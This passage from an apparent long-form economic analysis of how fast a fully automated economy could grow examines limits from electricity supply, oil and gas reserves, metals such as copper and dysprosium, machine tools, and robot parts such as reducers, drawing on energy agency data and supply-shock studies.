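| Today's mix | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Today's mix, with five times the capital for oil and gas extraction | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
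| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.4 |

Batteries reduce the solar economy's growth by about a third, and four hours of storage would not last through a night. Factories that ran only in daylight would need fewer batteries, but these rates depend on factories running around the clock. The solar and wind rates also leave out the extra transmission lines and backup plants that such a grid would need. A real grid would combine sources, which should reduce the need for storage, so 0.45 is not clearly an upper or a lower limit.

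The nuclear rate is probably too high in practice. Reactors produce nothing until they are complete, and Binder expects their long construction times to cause substantial delays. Late reactors are already slowing the growth of nuclear power in 2026, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

These results make Binder's main estimate look optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. To allow for poorer ores and a switch to renewable power, he doubles the capital that mining and drilling require, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Construction delays then lower it to 0.59. But the table gives only 0.45 for solar with batteries and 0.50 for nuclear before any delays. An average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years lowers the solar rate to about 0.4, so output doubles every 1.7 to 1.9 years. Binder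 accepts this in his later essay, writing that an electrified economy would have doubling times "closer to two years than one".

The first doubling would also take longer. If 13% of GDP is invested and capital is worth three years' GDP, Binder's formula for a separate automated sector gives a first doubling time of 3.7 years at a growth rate of 0.79 and 5.4 years at 0.45.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that solar power would slow growth more than the table above shows. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough of the industry's own product to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. It is about a month for machine tools and 1.6 years for electricity from utility-scale solar panels. No economy can grow faster than one divided by its longest payback time, which here is 0.64 a year, and Binder calculates a full rate of 0.48.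 The same economy would grow at 1.15 with today's energy mix, so solar power cuts growth by more than half. In the table, the cut is only 6% to 23%, depending on the year's costs, if the economy needs no storage. The size of the slowdown is therefore much less certain than one would think from rates given to two decimal places.

### How long oil, gas and coal would last

Binder estimates how much fuel it took to make the buildings and equipment that exist today, and assumes that doubling them would take as much again.

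| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Used to make today's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | about 1,500 | about 500 |
| Natural gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 38 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | over 9,600 | 130 |

Investment has averaged about a quarter of world GDP, and industries that make capital goods use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average. Together, these figures would suggest that 38% to 50% of all oil went into capital. Binder uses an estimate of one third, presumably because some of that capital has since worn out.

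An economy four times today's size would need three more capital stocks like the present one, which at 500 billion barrels of oil each would take all 1,500 billion barrels that remain. Binder also allows 200 to 500 billion barrels per added economy for transport, chemicals and other uses during the buildout, in which case oil would run out at about two and a half to three times today's size. That allowance looks generous for a doubling that takes four years, since the world now uses only about 146 billion barrels in four years for all purposes. Four times today's size is therefore a reasonable round figure for the limit.

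The rate of oil production could become a problem sooner than the size of the reserves. Using 500 billion barrels to double the world's capital in four years means using 125 billion a year, more than three times what the world produces now. Binder reports that costs already climb steeply above 110 million barrels a day, only a tenth more than today's output, as producers turn to oil sands and Arctic fields. The growing economy would need less than 125 billion barrels a year because it would build few houses or shops. The United States alone, with about a quarter of world GDP, could also grow much further before it used that much. Even so, in a worldwide transition, trucks and excavators would probably have to be electrified during the first doubling, well before the reserves ran out.

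Higher extraction costs would slow growth less than a physical shortage. Doubling the capital needed for each unit of oil and gas lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.73. A fivefold increase lowers it to 0.58, and a tenfold increase lowers it to 0.41.

Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, because the world has used only 16% of its gas but about half of its oil. Coal would last longer, though miners would have to dig deeper. Surface mines in the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, produce coal for $11 a short ton, compared with more than $60 for underground mines in Appalachia. Binder considers climate damage the real limit on coal and writes that burning it at this scale would be catastrophic.

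### Power shortages in 2025 and 2026

The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) and will use 33,600 in 2030, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. At that growth rate, 3.6% a year, electricity use would double in about 20 years. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* says the agency expects use to nearly double by 2050. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year. For the whole world, that would mean adding an average of about 7,000 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 1,100 in the forecast.

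China's electricity demand is growing faster than the average. It grew by 5.2% in 2025, and the IEA expects 5.5% growth in 2026, compared with close to 2% in the United States. At those rates, demand would double in 13 years in China and 35 in the United States.

These figures are a poor guide to how fast supply could grow, because power companies build only what they expect to sell. Data centres are a better test, since their owners want far more power than they can get. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 and those focused on AI used 50% more. Growth of 17% a year would nearly double their use in four years, but data centres started from less than 2% of world electricity use.

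Data centres already face shortages, although their projected growth is small relative to the world's electricity use. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an increase of roughly 500 over five years. This increase is less than 2% of the world's present electricity use, and AI facilities account for about three quarters of it. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, compares the increase to the electricity use of Great Britain and reports that the agency counted 93 very large sites, with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts. According to the outlook, slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging will limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support.

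Gas turbines and transformers are among the scarcest equipment. Supplies of both tightened over the past year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that turbine orders for data centres rose by 70% in 2025. Some American developers are burning gas on site to avoid long waits for a grid connection, and their plants lengthen the queue for turbines. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply between 15 and 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Udinmwen (2026), in *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, also describes interest in private power plants.

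Manufacturers could build more turbine factories, but they risk having idle plants if the AI boom ends. That risk would be much smaller in a transition to full automation, because almost every industry would need more power for years. The first new factories would still take a year or two to open.

Investment in electricity generation has risen by almost 70% since 2015, to $1 trillion a year, while spending on grids has grown at less than half that pace, to $400 billion, according to New Energy World. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a connection, including power plants, batteries and large customers such as data centres. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. If so, up to about two thirds of the queue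 depends more on how operators run existing lines than on building new ones. The rest needs new lines and substations. The agency thinks grid investment must rise by about half by 2030 even to meet growth in electricity demand of 3.6% a year, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

### How fast solar power could expand

Solar panels are the best candidate for rapid expansion because factories can mass-produce them and a solar farm can start generating electricity before it is finished. In 2025 solar power met more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy demand, the largest share of any source, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

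Yearly solar installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 460 in 2023, doubling every 2.7 years on average. Towards the end of that period, production was doubling about every 18 months. Growth has since slowed. New Energy World puts installations at about 540 gigawatts a year in late 2025, which implies growth of at most 17% a year.

Those ratings are for full sunlight. At a sunny site, Binder's figures imply that a panel delivers about 16% of its rating on average, after allowing for night, clouds, dust and heat. Panels rated at 540 gigawatts therefore generate about 760 terawatt-hours a year. Matching the world's present supply of 28,200 terawatt-hours would take about 20,000 gigawatts of new panels. The time this would take depends mainly on how fast yearly installations grow from 540 gigawatts:

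| Growth in yearly installations | Years until new panels match today's electricity supply |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| 17% a year | 12 |
| Doubling every 2.7 years, the average from 2010 to 2023 | 9.2 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 6.3 |
| Doubling every 9.5 months | 4.0 |

Even if solar power resumed its fastest recent growth and sustained it, doubling world electricity supply with solar alone would take 6.3 years. Existing factories can make more panels than people now install. If they could make twice as many, the time would fall to 4.9 years. But an economy that was also replacing its oil and gas would need more than twice as much electricity before its output had doubled.

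Forecasters disagree about whether exponential growth in solar installations will return. In the IEA scenario that assumes no new policies, installations stay near 540 gigawatts a year until 2035. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management says more broadly, in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Michael Cembalest Does the Math on the Energy Transition*, that the energy transition is "linear" and not geometric. That is a fair description of a market limited by demand and grid connections, but it is weaker evidence about an economy where buyers would take all the power they could get, because panel factories already have spare capacity. Such an economy would still need batteries and power lines to grow as fast as the panels.

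Solar panels could become much quicker to make. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, largely because manufacturers design them to last 25 years outdoors. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sketches a thin plastic panel that lasts one year and rolls out over the ground like the sheeting farmers use to cover soil. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Binder finds that the energy supply could double in 16 days, even after counting the factories and construction delays. The design relies on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. It therefore shows what later technology might allow, but is of little help in judging the first doubling.

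### Permits, land and climate

Robots could relieve several of today's shortages. They could string power lines, assemble transformers and staff turbine factories at night, and AI could carry out the engineering studies that grid operators require before connecting a new plant. The robots and factories would take time to build, so these gains would be delayed, but they would grow with the economy.

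Permitting would not speed up in the same way. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes no regulatory delay in its fastest case, which would require governments to approve thousands of power stations and lines almost at once. In the small machinery and power economy, running existing power plants for longer hours gave factories enough spare electricity for the first 1.3 years. A wait for permits would therefore do little harm if new power stations still opened by then. A delay of several years would leave new factories without power, however many robots were available to build them.

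The world has enough land for solar panels to provide the first few doublings of electricity supply. Binder's plastic panel would deliver about 40 watts per square metre on average, so doubling world supply would take about 80,000 square kilometres of panels, nearly the area of Austria. Less efficient panels and the gaps between rows would increase this several times. Getting permission to use particular sites is harder than finding enough land, especially for power lines, because a single refusal can block a route hundreds of kilometres long. Industrial Info Resources notes that opponents in the United States are already trying to pause or ban data-centre construction. Developers can move a data centre or a factory to a more welcoming district, but they cannot always reroute the power line that supplies it.

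Climate damage would limit growth only if governments acted on it. The fastest path would probably use coal and gas to power the first solar and battery factories, then switch to solar power as those factories grew. A government that banned new fossil-fuel plants from the start would avoid those emissions, but it would have to accept the slower growth of solar and nuclear power while the economy was still short of machines to build them.

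## Metals, machine tools and other scarce inputs

Electricity supply is slow to expand because the industry is so large. Other inputs make up very little of an economy's spending, but production might stop without them. Power stations need copper wire, robots need strong magnets for their motors, and nearly every factory depends on machine tools (the lathes, mills and presses that cut and shape metal).

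### When a small input can stop a large economy

Economists often judge an industry's importance by a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, a small fall in an industry's productivity reduces national output by that fall multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales of 1% of GDP becomes 10% less productive, output falls by about 0.1%. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows why this rule fails for large shocks. Electricity producers and Walmart each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, but losing half the country's electricity would do far more harm than losing half of Walmart.

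Shoppers can go to another shop, while few producers can replace electricity. Suppose 1% of all spending goes to one input, its supply falls by half, and the supply of everything else stays the same. If θ is the elasticity of substitution between this input and everything else, then output as a fraction of its old level is

(0.01 × 0.5^((θ − 1)/θ) + 0.99)^(θ/(θ − 1)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost when the input halves | Share of spending on the input afterwards | Limit on total output if the input never grows |
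|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50% | 100% | today's level |
| 0.05 | 36% | nearly 100% | 1.3 times today's |
| 0.1 | 18% | 84% | 1.7 times |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 14% | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 2% | 100 times |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1% | none |

Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.7%, which is about right for any elasticity of 0.5 or more. Below 0.2, the loss rises steeply.

The last column matters most for a growing economy. If everything else doubles while one input stays the same, that input becomes as scarce, relative to the rest, as if its supply had halved. The economy could double six times before reaching the limit if the elasticity is 0.5, but would reach it before the second doubling if the elasticity is 0.2.

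The spending column gives a reason to doubt that very low elasticities last. At an elasticity of 0.1, the input's price would rise about a thousandfold relative to everything else. Producers would redesign almost anything to avoid paying that much, although redesign takes time.

### Why substitution is harder in months than in years

Over time, people and equipment can also move. Suppose each worker making the input now produces half as much of it. If workers cannot change jobs, its supply halves, and so does the output of the whole economy if inputs must be used in fixed proportions. If workers can move freely, about another 1% of the workforce goes into making the input, and total output falls by only about 1%, even without a substitute. Baqaee and Farhi consider the case without movement more realistic for the short run and the case with free movement better suited to the medium and long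 run.

One short-run calibration sets the elasticity of substitution between different intermediate inputs at 0.001, which means firms must use them in practically fixed proportions. In *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), a surprise shortage at first limits firms to what their existing suppliers can deliver. Prices adjust in the medium run, and Hulten's theorem holds again in the long run. Low elasticities also make uneven growth harmful, because a shortfall in one industry hurts more than an equal surplus in another helps. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) finds that fluctuations can therefore lower average productivity even when they cancel out on average.

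Baqaee and Farhi estimate that by 1980, after the oil crises of the 1970s, the world was producing 13% less crude oil than the earlier trend implied. At oil's 1972 share of world GDP, 1.8%, this would have lowered world output by 0.23%. But by 1979 the share had risen to 7.6%, and averaging the two shares gives a loss of 0.61%, almost three times as large. This estimate leaves out further losses from lower investment and employment.

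### Parts from Japan and gas from Russia

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan, and factories in the United States soon ran short of Japanese parts. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used the disaster to measure how well the factories could manage without those parts. They compared the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies with other multinationals, weighted to match them in size and industry. Inputs from Japan made up about 22% of the subsidiaries' input costs but 1% of other firms'. Customs records showed each firm's monthly imports. Monthly output was not recorded, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy.

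Output fell roughly one for one with imported inputs, as it would if production required inputs in fixed proportions. In May output was 53% below trend, and imports did not recover until October. Production records from Japanese-owned car plants in North America, which do not rely on exports as a proxy for output, show a similar drop of 59%.

Boehm and colleagues estimated elasticities of substitution from the six months before and after the disaster. For the Japanese subsidiaries, the elasticity was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials and the firm's own labour and equipment. For other firms that used Japanese inputs, the elasticity between materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62. The subsidiaries bought mostly from their own parent companies, presumably specialised parts that nobody else made. The economists caution that elasticities depend on the time horizon.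 This disruption lasted only months, so firms had little time to find new suppliers and little reason to redesign their products.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records of which firms bought from which to trace the same disaster through supply chains. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Over the next year, sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms with suppliers in the disaster area, and by 2.8 points at those firms' customers. The disaster took an estimated 0.47 points off Japan's GDP growth, compared with 0.21 if firms inside and outside the area had not traded with each other. Supply chains therefore more than doubled the damage, but the total was under half a percent of GDP even in a country with closely linked industries.

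Germany's loss of Russian gas tested forecasts that economists had published beforehand. Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. In March 2022, Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and other economists predicted that a complete cutoff would lower GDP by 1% to 3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted a drop of 6% to 12%, and the chief executive of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the economy. Russia reduced deliveries in June and stopped them at the end of August.

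Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report in *The Power of Substitution* that Germany then replaced much of the gas with imports from other countries. Between July 2022 and March 2023 it used about 20% less gas than in previous years, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. Production of energy-intensive goods such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. GDP shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Two of the three economists were judging their own forecast, and nobody can observe how Germany would have grown with Russian gas. Still, the loss cannot have been 12%, because the economy would then have had to grow by about that much without the cutoff.

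Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecast held up, but stresses that such predictions assume governments let prices signal scarcity. The size of the shortage also matters, because a little flexibility is enough to deal with a moderate shortage but not a severe one. Moll and colleagues calculate that at an elasticity of 0.05, a 20% cut in gas reduces output by only 2.7%, compared with 20% under fixed proportions. Their result corresponds to a cost share of about 1%, the same as in the table above, where losing half the input at the same elasticity reduces output by 36%.

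Gas from one supplier is also easier to replace with gas from another than a Japanese gearbox made for one model of car. Copper and steel are like gas in this respect, while machine-tool controls and the gearboxes in robot joints are more like the Japanese parts. Germany could also buy gas and gas-intensive products from countries that had not lost their supply, but in a worldwide transition every country would be short of the same things.

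### Poorer ores

Miners tend to dig the richest deposits first. If ore contains half as much metal, they must dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes about twice the equipment. Smelting costs stay the same because the mine first concentrates the ore to a standard purity. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder therefore assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore grade.

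Copper is the most important case. Average grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take roughly as much again. Binder estimates how the grade of the poorest ore in use would change as the economy grew, and how much more capital mines would need per tonne:

| Size of the economy | Copper grade | Capital per tonne, copper | Nickel | Iron | Dysprosium |
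|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | unchanged | 1.7 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times | 4 times | 1.4 times | 7 times |

These increases hardly affect growth, because metal mines are a tiny part of the economy's capital. Doubling the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.788 to 0.786, and even a tenfold increase lowers it only to 0.770. Binder finds that realistic increases for all metals and minerals lower it by about 0.02. In the interview with Moorhouse, he also argued that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth.

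As a claim about cost, that is convincing for the first few doublings. The estimate for an economy ten times today's size is much weaker. By Binder's rule, such an economy would need 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, more than the 5 to 6 billion tonnes that geologists think exist in all deposits, including undiscovered ones. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that the extrapolation probably stops holding around this point.

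The rate of mining would become a limit sooner. Producing 800 million tonnes of copper in four years means mining 200 million tonnes a year, nearly nine times today's 23 million. As with oil, a growing economy would need less than this, but copper production would still have to rise several-fold. Binder's growth rates include the cost of equipping the extra mines, but they are based on the assumption that mines can expand as readily as factories.

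Aluminium could replace much of the copper. It conducts 61% as well as copper, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to do the same job, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 30% larger and heavier, which most industrial users could accept. Aluminium ore is plentiful, but smelting a tonne of the metal takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Replacing all 800 million tonnes of copper would take about 400 million tonnes of aluminium and 6,000 terawatt-hours, or roughly a fifth of the electricity the world now uses in a year. Generating that much over four years would be manageable, though it would add to demand when power was already short.

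### Dysprosium

Dysprosium, a rare-earth metal, is harder to replace. It makes up 2% to 4% of the strongest permanent magnets when they have to work at high temperatures, as in many electric motors. Rare earths are plentiful, but they occur together in fixed proportions, so miners who want more dysprosium must also extract the others. Binder estimates that they would have to process 50 to 100 times the mass of the dysprosium they wanted. Today they could not sell all the rest. If demand for magnets were high enough, they could store or discard the surplus, which would cost little compared with the motors.

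Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, so motors that use them tend to be larger and heavier. Engineers can also build motors without permanent magnets. These options limit how much dysprosium could matter in the long run. They would help less in the first year, because factories would already have tooling for one design of motor.

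Politics could cause a shortage of dysprosium sooner than geology could. Most of it comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for dysprosium and six other rare earths, and within about two months some carmakers abroad had paused production for lack of magnets, even though dysprosium accounts for a negligible part of a car's cost. Missing Japanese parts stopped assembly lines in a similar way in 2011. Building mines and separation plants elsewhere would take years, and robots could speed up the construction but not the permitting.

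Iridium shows how a change of design can remove a shortage. The world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes a year. Electrolysers make hydrogen from water, and one type needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt, so the entire supply would be enough for less than 20 gigawatts a year. But the alkaline electrolyser, another established type, needs no iridium.

### Machine tools, which make more machine tools

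A lathe is made largely of castings, shafts, gears and screws that other machine tools have cut to shape, so a shortage of machine tools also limits the supply of new ones. World output of machine tools is on the order of $100 billion a year, about a thousandth of world GDP, and China, Japan and Germany together account for more than half of it.

In the maximum-growth mix, machinery takes up 16 times its present share of output. If total output also doubled, the machine tool industry would have to grow about 30-fold to keep pace with machinery. Machine tools have a payback time of only about a month, so this could be possible within a few years, though it would not be if the industry grew like most others.

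Suppose the industry and its suppliers keep every machine they make, and each new machine takes a year to build, install and bring into use. Capacity stays flat for the first year. In the second year, machines ordered at the start come into use at a rate of 12 times the original stock per year, and capacity reaches 30 times its original level 2.4 years after the start. With a half-year delay, reaching that level takes 1.5 years. With a one-year delay and a payback time of three months instead of one, it takes 3.5 years. Tripling the payback time thus adds about as much time as lengthening the delay by six months or a little more.

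These times are lower limits because they assume that other industries get no new machine tools until the end, and that toolmakers can get castings, precision bearings and electronic controls as fast as they need them. Binder gives lead times of weeks for standard machinery and more than a year for some specialised equipment, and the most accurate parts have to be ground on specialised machines. Still, large increases are possible, as American toolmakers multiplied their output several-fold early in the Second World War.

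Machine tools are therefore more likely to delay the transition than to limit growth afterwards. The longest delays would probably come from components that only a few firms know how to make, such as the controls.

### What broad industry data hide

Binder's 71-industry model of the transition puts machine tools in the same row as farm equipment and air conditioners. It groups dysprosium with other ores, so even a sevenfold rise in dysprosium's cost would barely change the row's average. The model treats everything in a row as interchangeable, as with the harvesters in Feldman's economy, but the evidence from 2011 suggests there is almost no substitution in the first few months.

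If the supply of a component cannot expand for two years but can then grow as fast as buyers need, it delays everything that depends on it by at most two years. A first doubling of electricity that would have taken four years would then take up to six. The delay is shorter if builders use the time to finish the rest of each factory. Ten such components would not cause ten times the delay, because their makers could all expand at once. The delays add up only if one component is needed to make the next, as when a bearing plant needs grinding machines whose makers first need better bearings.

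The economy would run into the limits in the table above only if a shortage lasted. That could happen with an input that industry cannot make more of, such as a metal with few deposits and no substitute, but none of the metals in Binder's review clearly fits this description over the first two doublings. Narrow shortages would therefore probably not lower his maximum growth rates, but they could lengthen his transition times. A delay of one or two years seems plausible, although no study has measured it component by component.

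### Countries that import key inputs

Binder's maximum growth rate leaves out foreign trade, and *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* holds net exports fixed, so neither calculation covers what would happen if exporters kept their machines for themselves.

Losing imported machines would do limited damage if the country already made similar goods, since halving the supply of machines in Feldman's model causes a delay of only about a year. Losing a product that the country does not make at all could do much more damage, because its engineers would first have to learn to make it. An input-output table does not show how long that takes. AI could shorten the learning, particularly where designs are available, but each attempt at a precise part or a chemical separation would still take time.

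The closed-economy calculation therefore suits the whole world, or a group of countries that includes the main producers of machine tools, chips and magnets, better than it suits any single country. The United States makes a wider range of goods than most countries but would still depend on foreign toolmakers and Chinese rare earths. A smaller country could follow the same path only if its suppliers kept selling to it.

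Stockpiles would protect a country best against losing inputs it needs in small amounts, such as dysprosium. They would be much less useful for machine tools, because within two or three years a fast-growing economy would need many times more than anyone had stored.

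## Building the robots, and the work that still needs people

An automated economy would need robots as well as machine tools, and the world makes very few that could do a factory worker's job. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025, and how quickly output has been doubling since 2022:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
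| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output has grown fastest, but from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Its growth is therefore a poor guide to how quickly manufacturers could supply factories. Robotic arms have been useful for decades, yet their output grows slowly. Binder argues that the obstacle was control, because arms could not see or think and engineers had to program every movement in advance at great cost. Capable AI would remove most of that cost without changing the arm.

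### The parts that would run out first

Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each robot part with the number each robot needs. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful. Building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make. Current output of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and current output of servo motors for about 4.5 million.

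The tightest limit on humanoid production comes from reducers, the precision gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The fairly simple design in the survey includes six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the output of 2025, but reaching it would use all the reducers of both types, including those that now go to other machines. More dexterous hands would lower the limit. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

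Reducer production should be easier to expand than computer chip production, since reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with one. Staffing the robot factories would be a smaller problem. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total.

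They imagine that robots become capable of most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand jumps. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, especially with reducers. Extrapolating from past surges in demand, including wartime ones, gives a higher range of 10 to 30 million.

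### Robots made and robots in use

At emergency utilisation, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* projects 20 million robots at work about four years after full automation and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder finds this path broadly comparable to Epoch AI's estimate, which he gives as 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. However, his 20 million is the number of robots in use, while Epoch AI's figure is annual production.

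Suppose humanoid output stays at 200,000 a year for the first year of the surge, while firms build factories, then grows at a steady percentage rate to between 5 and 10 million a year by the end of the third year, and doubles in the fourth. The world would have roughly 3 to 5 million new humanoids after three years and 10 to 20 million after four.

Binder's path is therefore at the top of the range, even though his model covers only the United States and Epoch AI's estimate covers the world. But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the whole expansion, without help from advanced AI or the robots themselves. Binder's robots also need not be humanoids. He expects a workforce of robotic arms, manipulators on mobile bases, and self-driving excavators and cranes, not all of which need humanoid parts such as elbows.

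A slower start would do less harm than one might expect from the gap in numbers, because a robot that works around the clock replaces about four people. Even 10 million robots would do the work of 40 million people.

### Why robots are a small part of the cost

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. Working all 8,760 hours of the year, it would produce about $263,000 of work, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. By comparison, the steel mill in the background section has plant worth 18 months of its sales. Robots therefore add little to the capital that an industry already needs.

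The six-week payback assumes that the robot works every hour of the year at a person's speed, and it leaves out the cost of computing. On Binder's central estimate, computing adds $14,000 per robot and lengthens the payback to about nine weeks. The price of the robot's body is also a forecast. Binder puts current full-size humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500 and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000. He considers a cost below $100,000 plausible with mass production.

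If a robot body cost $100,000 and worked 16 hours a day at half a person's speed, it would take 14 months to pay for itself. It would still be a good investment, but robots would no longer be a minor cost. The payback is about ten times as long as Binder's, and a tenfold rise in the combined cost of robots and computing cuts his maximum growth rate by about two-fifths. Wages would also fall once robots competed for the same jobs. This would lengthen the payback in money but would not change the amount of steel and machining in a robot, which limits growth.

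All of this assumes that robots can do the job. Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids can do little useful work. Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, he concedes current humanoids may lack dexterity and intelligence but argues that advanced AI would make both problems straightforward to solve.

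### If one task in twenty still needs people

Binder argues that a small remainder of human work would hardly slow growth at first, because the people whom machines replaced could do it. If 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks and machines take over 19 of them, the 95 displaced workers can join the five on the last task. That task can then expand 20-fold, and so can output, before the economy runs short of people. In Binder's transition model, with a six-month construction lag, a 20-fold expansion would take about nine years. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, a forecast about technology that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

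The requirements for a single doubling of output are much less strict. People could still do half of all the work, provided that workers from other jobs moved into that half.

That condition is the weak point. If only one in five of the 95 displaced workers could learn the last task, 24 people would do it and output could grow only 4.8-fold. But many displaced workers could stay in their industry. A machinery firm whose robots had taken over 19 tasks in 20 could make 20 times as much with its present staff, if they could all do the twentieth. Even if the firm had to grow 30-fold during the first doubling of total output, it would need only 50% more staff than it has now.

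Binder's figure also depends on human tasks being spread evenly across industries. Construction's share of output is about four times as large in the maximum-growth mix as it is today. If all the human tasks were in construction, each dollar of total output would therefore need about four times as much human work as it does now, and the economy would run short of people after growing about fivefold. If the tasks were all in hospitals and schools, the machine-making industries would not run short of people.

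Every industry could still need people to check the work of machines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth is limited by the cost of human verification rather than the cost of automation. This work would be spread fairly evenly across industries, as Binder's figure requires, but people who had spent their careers on an assembly line might not be able to do it.

### Weak links

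*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the best-known case for slow growth and is the source of the forecast of only 4% more output by 2040. In its model, every task is essential, and the scarcest task limits total output. Either machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, θ, is 0.3.

They start with an extreme case. Suppose machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts, those tasks accounted for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

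(1/(1 − *s*))^(θ/(1 − θ)).

Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work is about a third of GDP, and an unlimited supply would raise output by about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a later calculation by Jones in which cognitive labour is half of all inputs and replacing all of it also adds 19%. The formula gives that result if the elasticity is 0.2.

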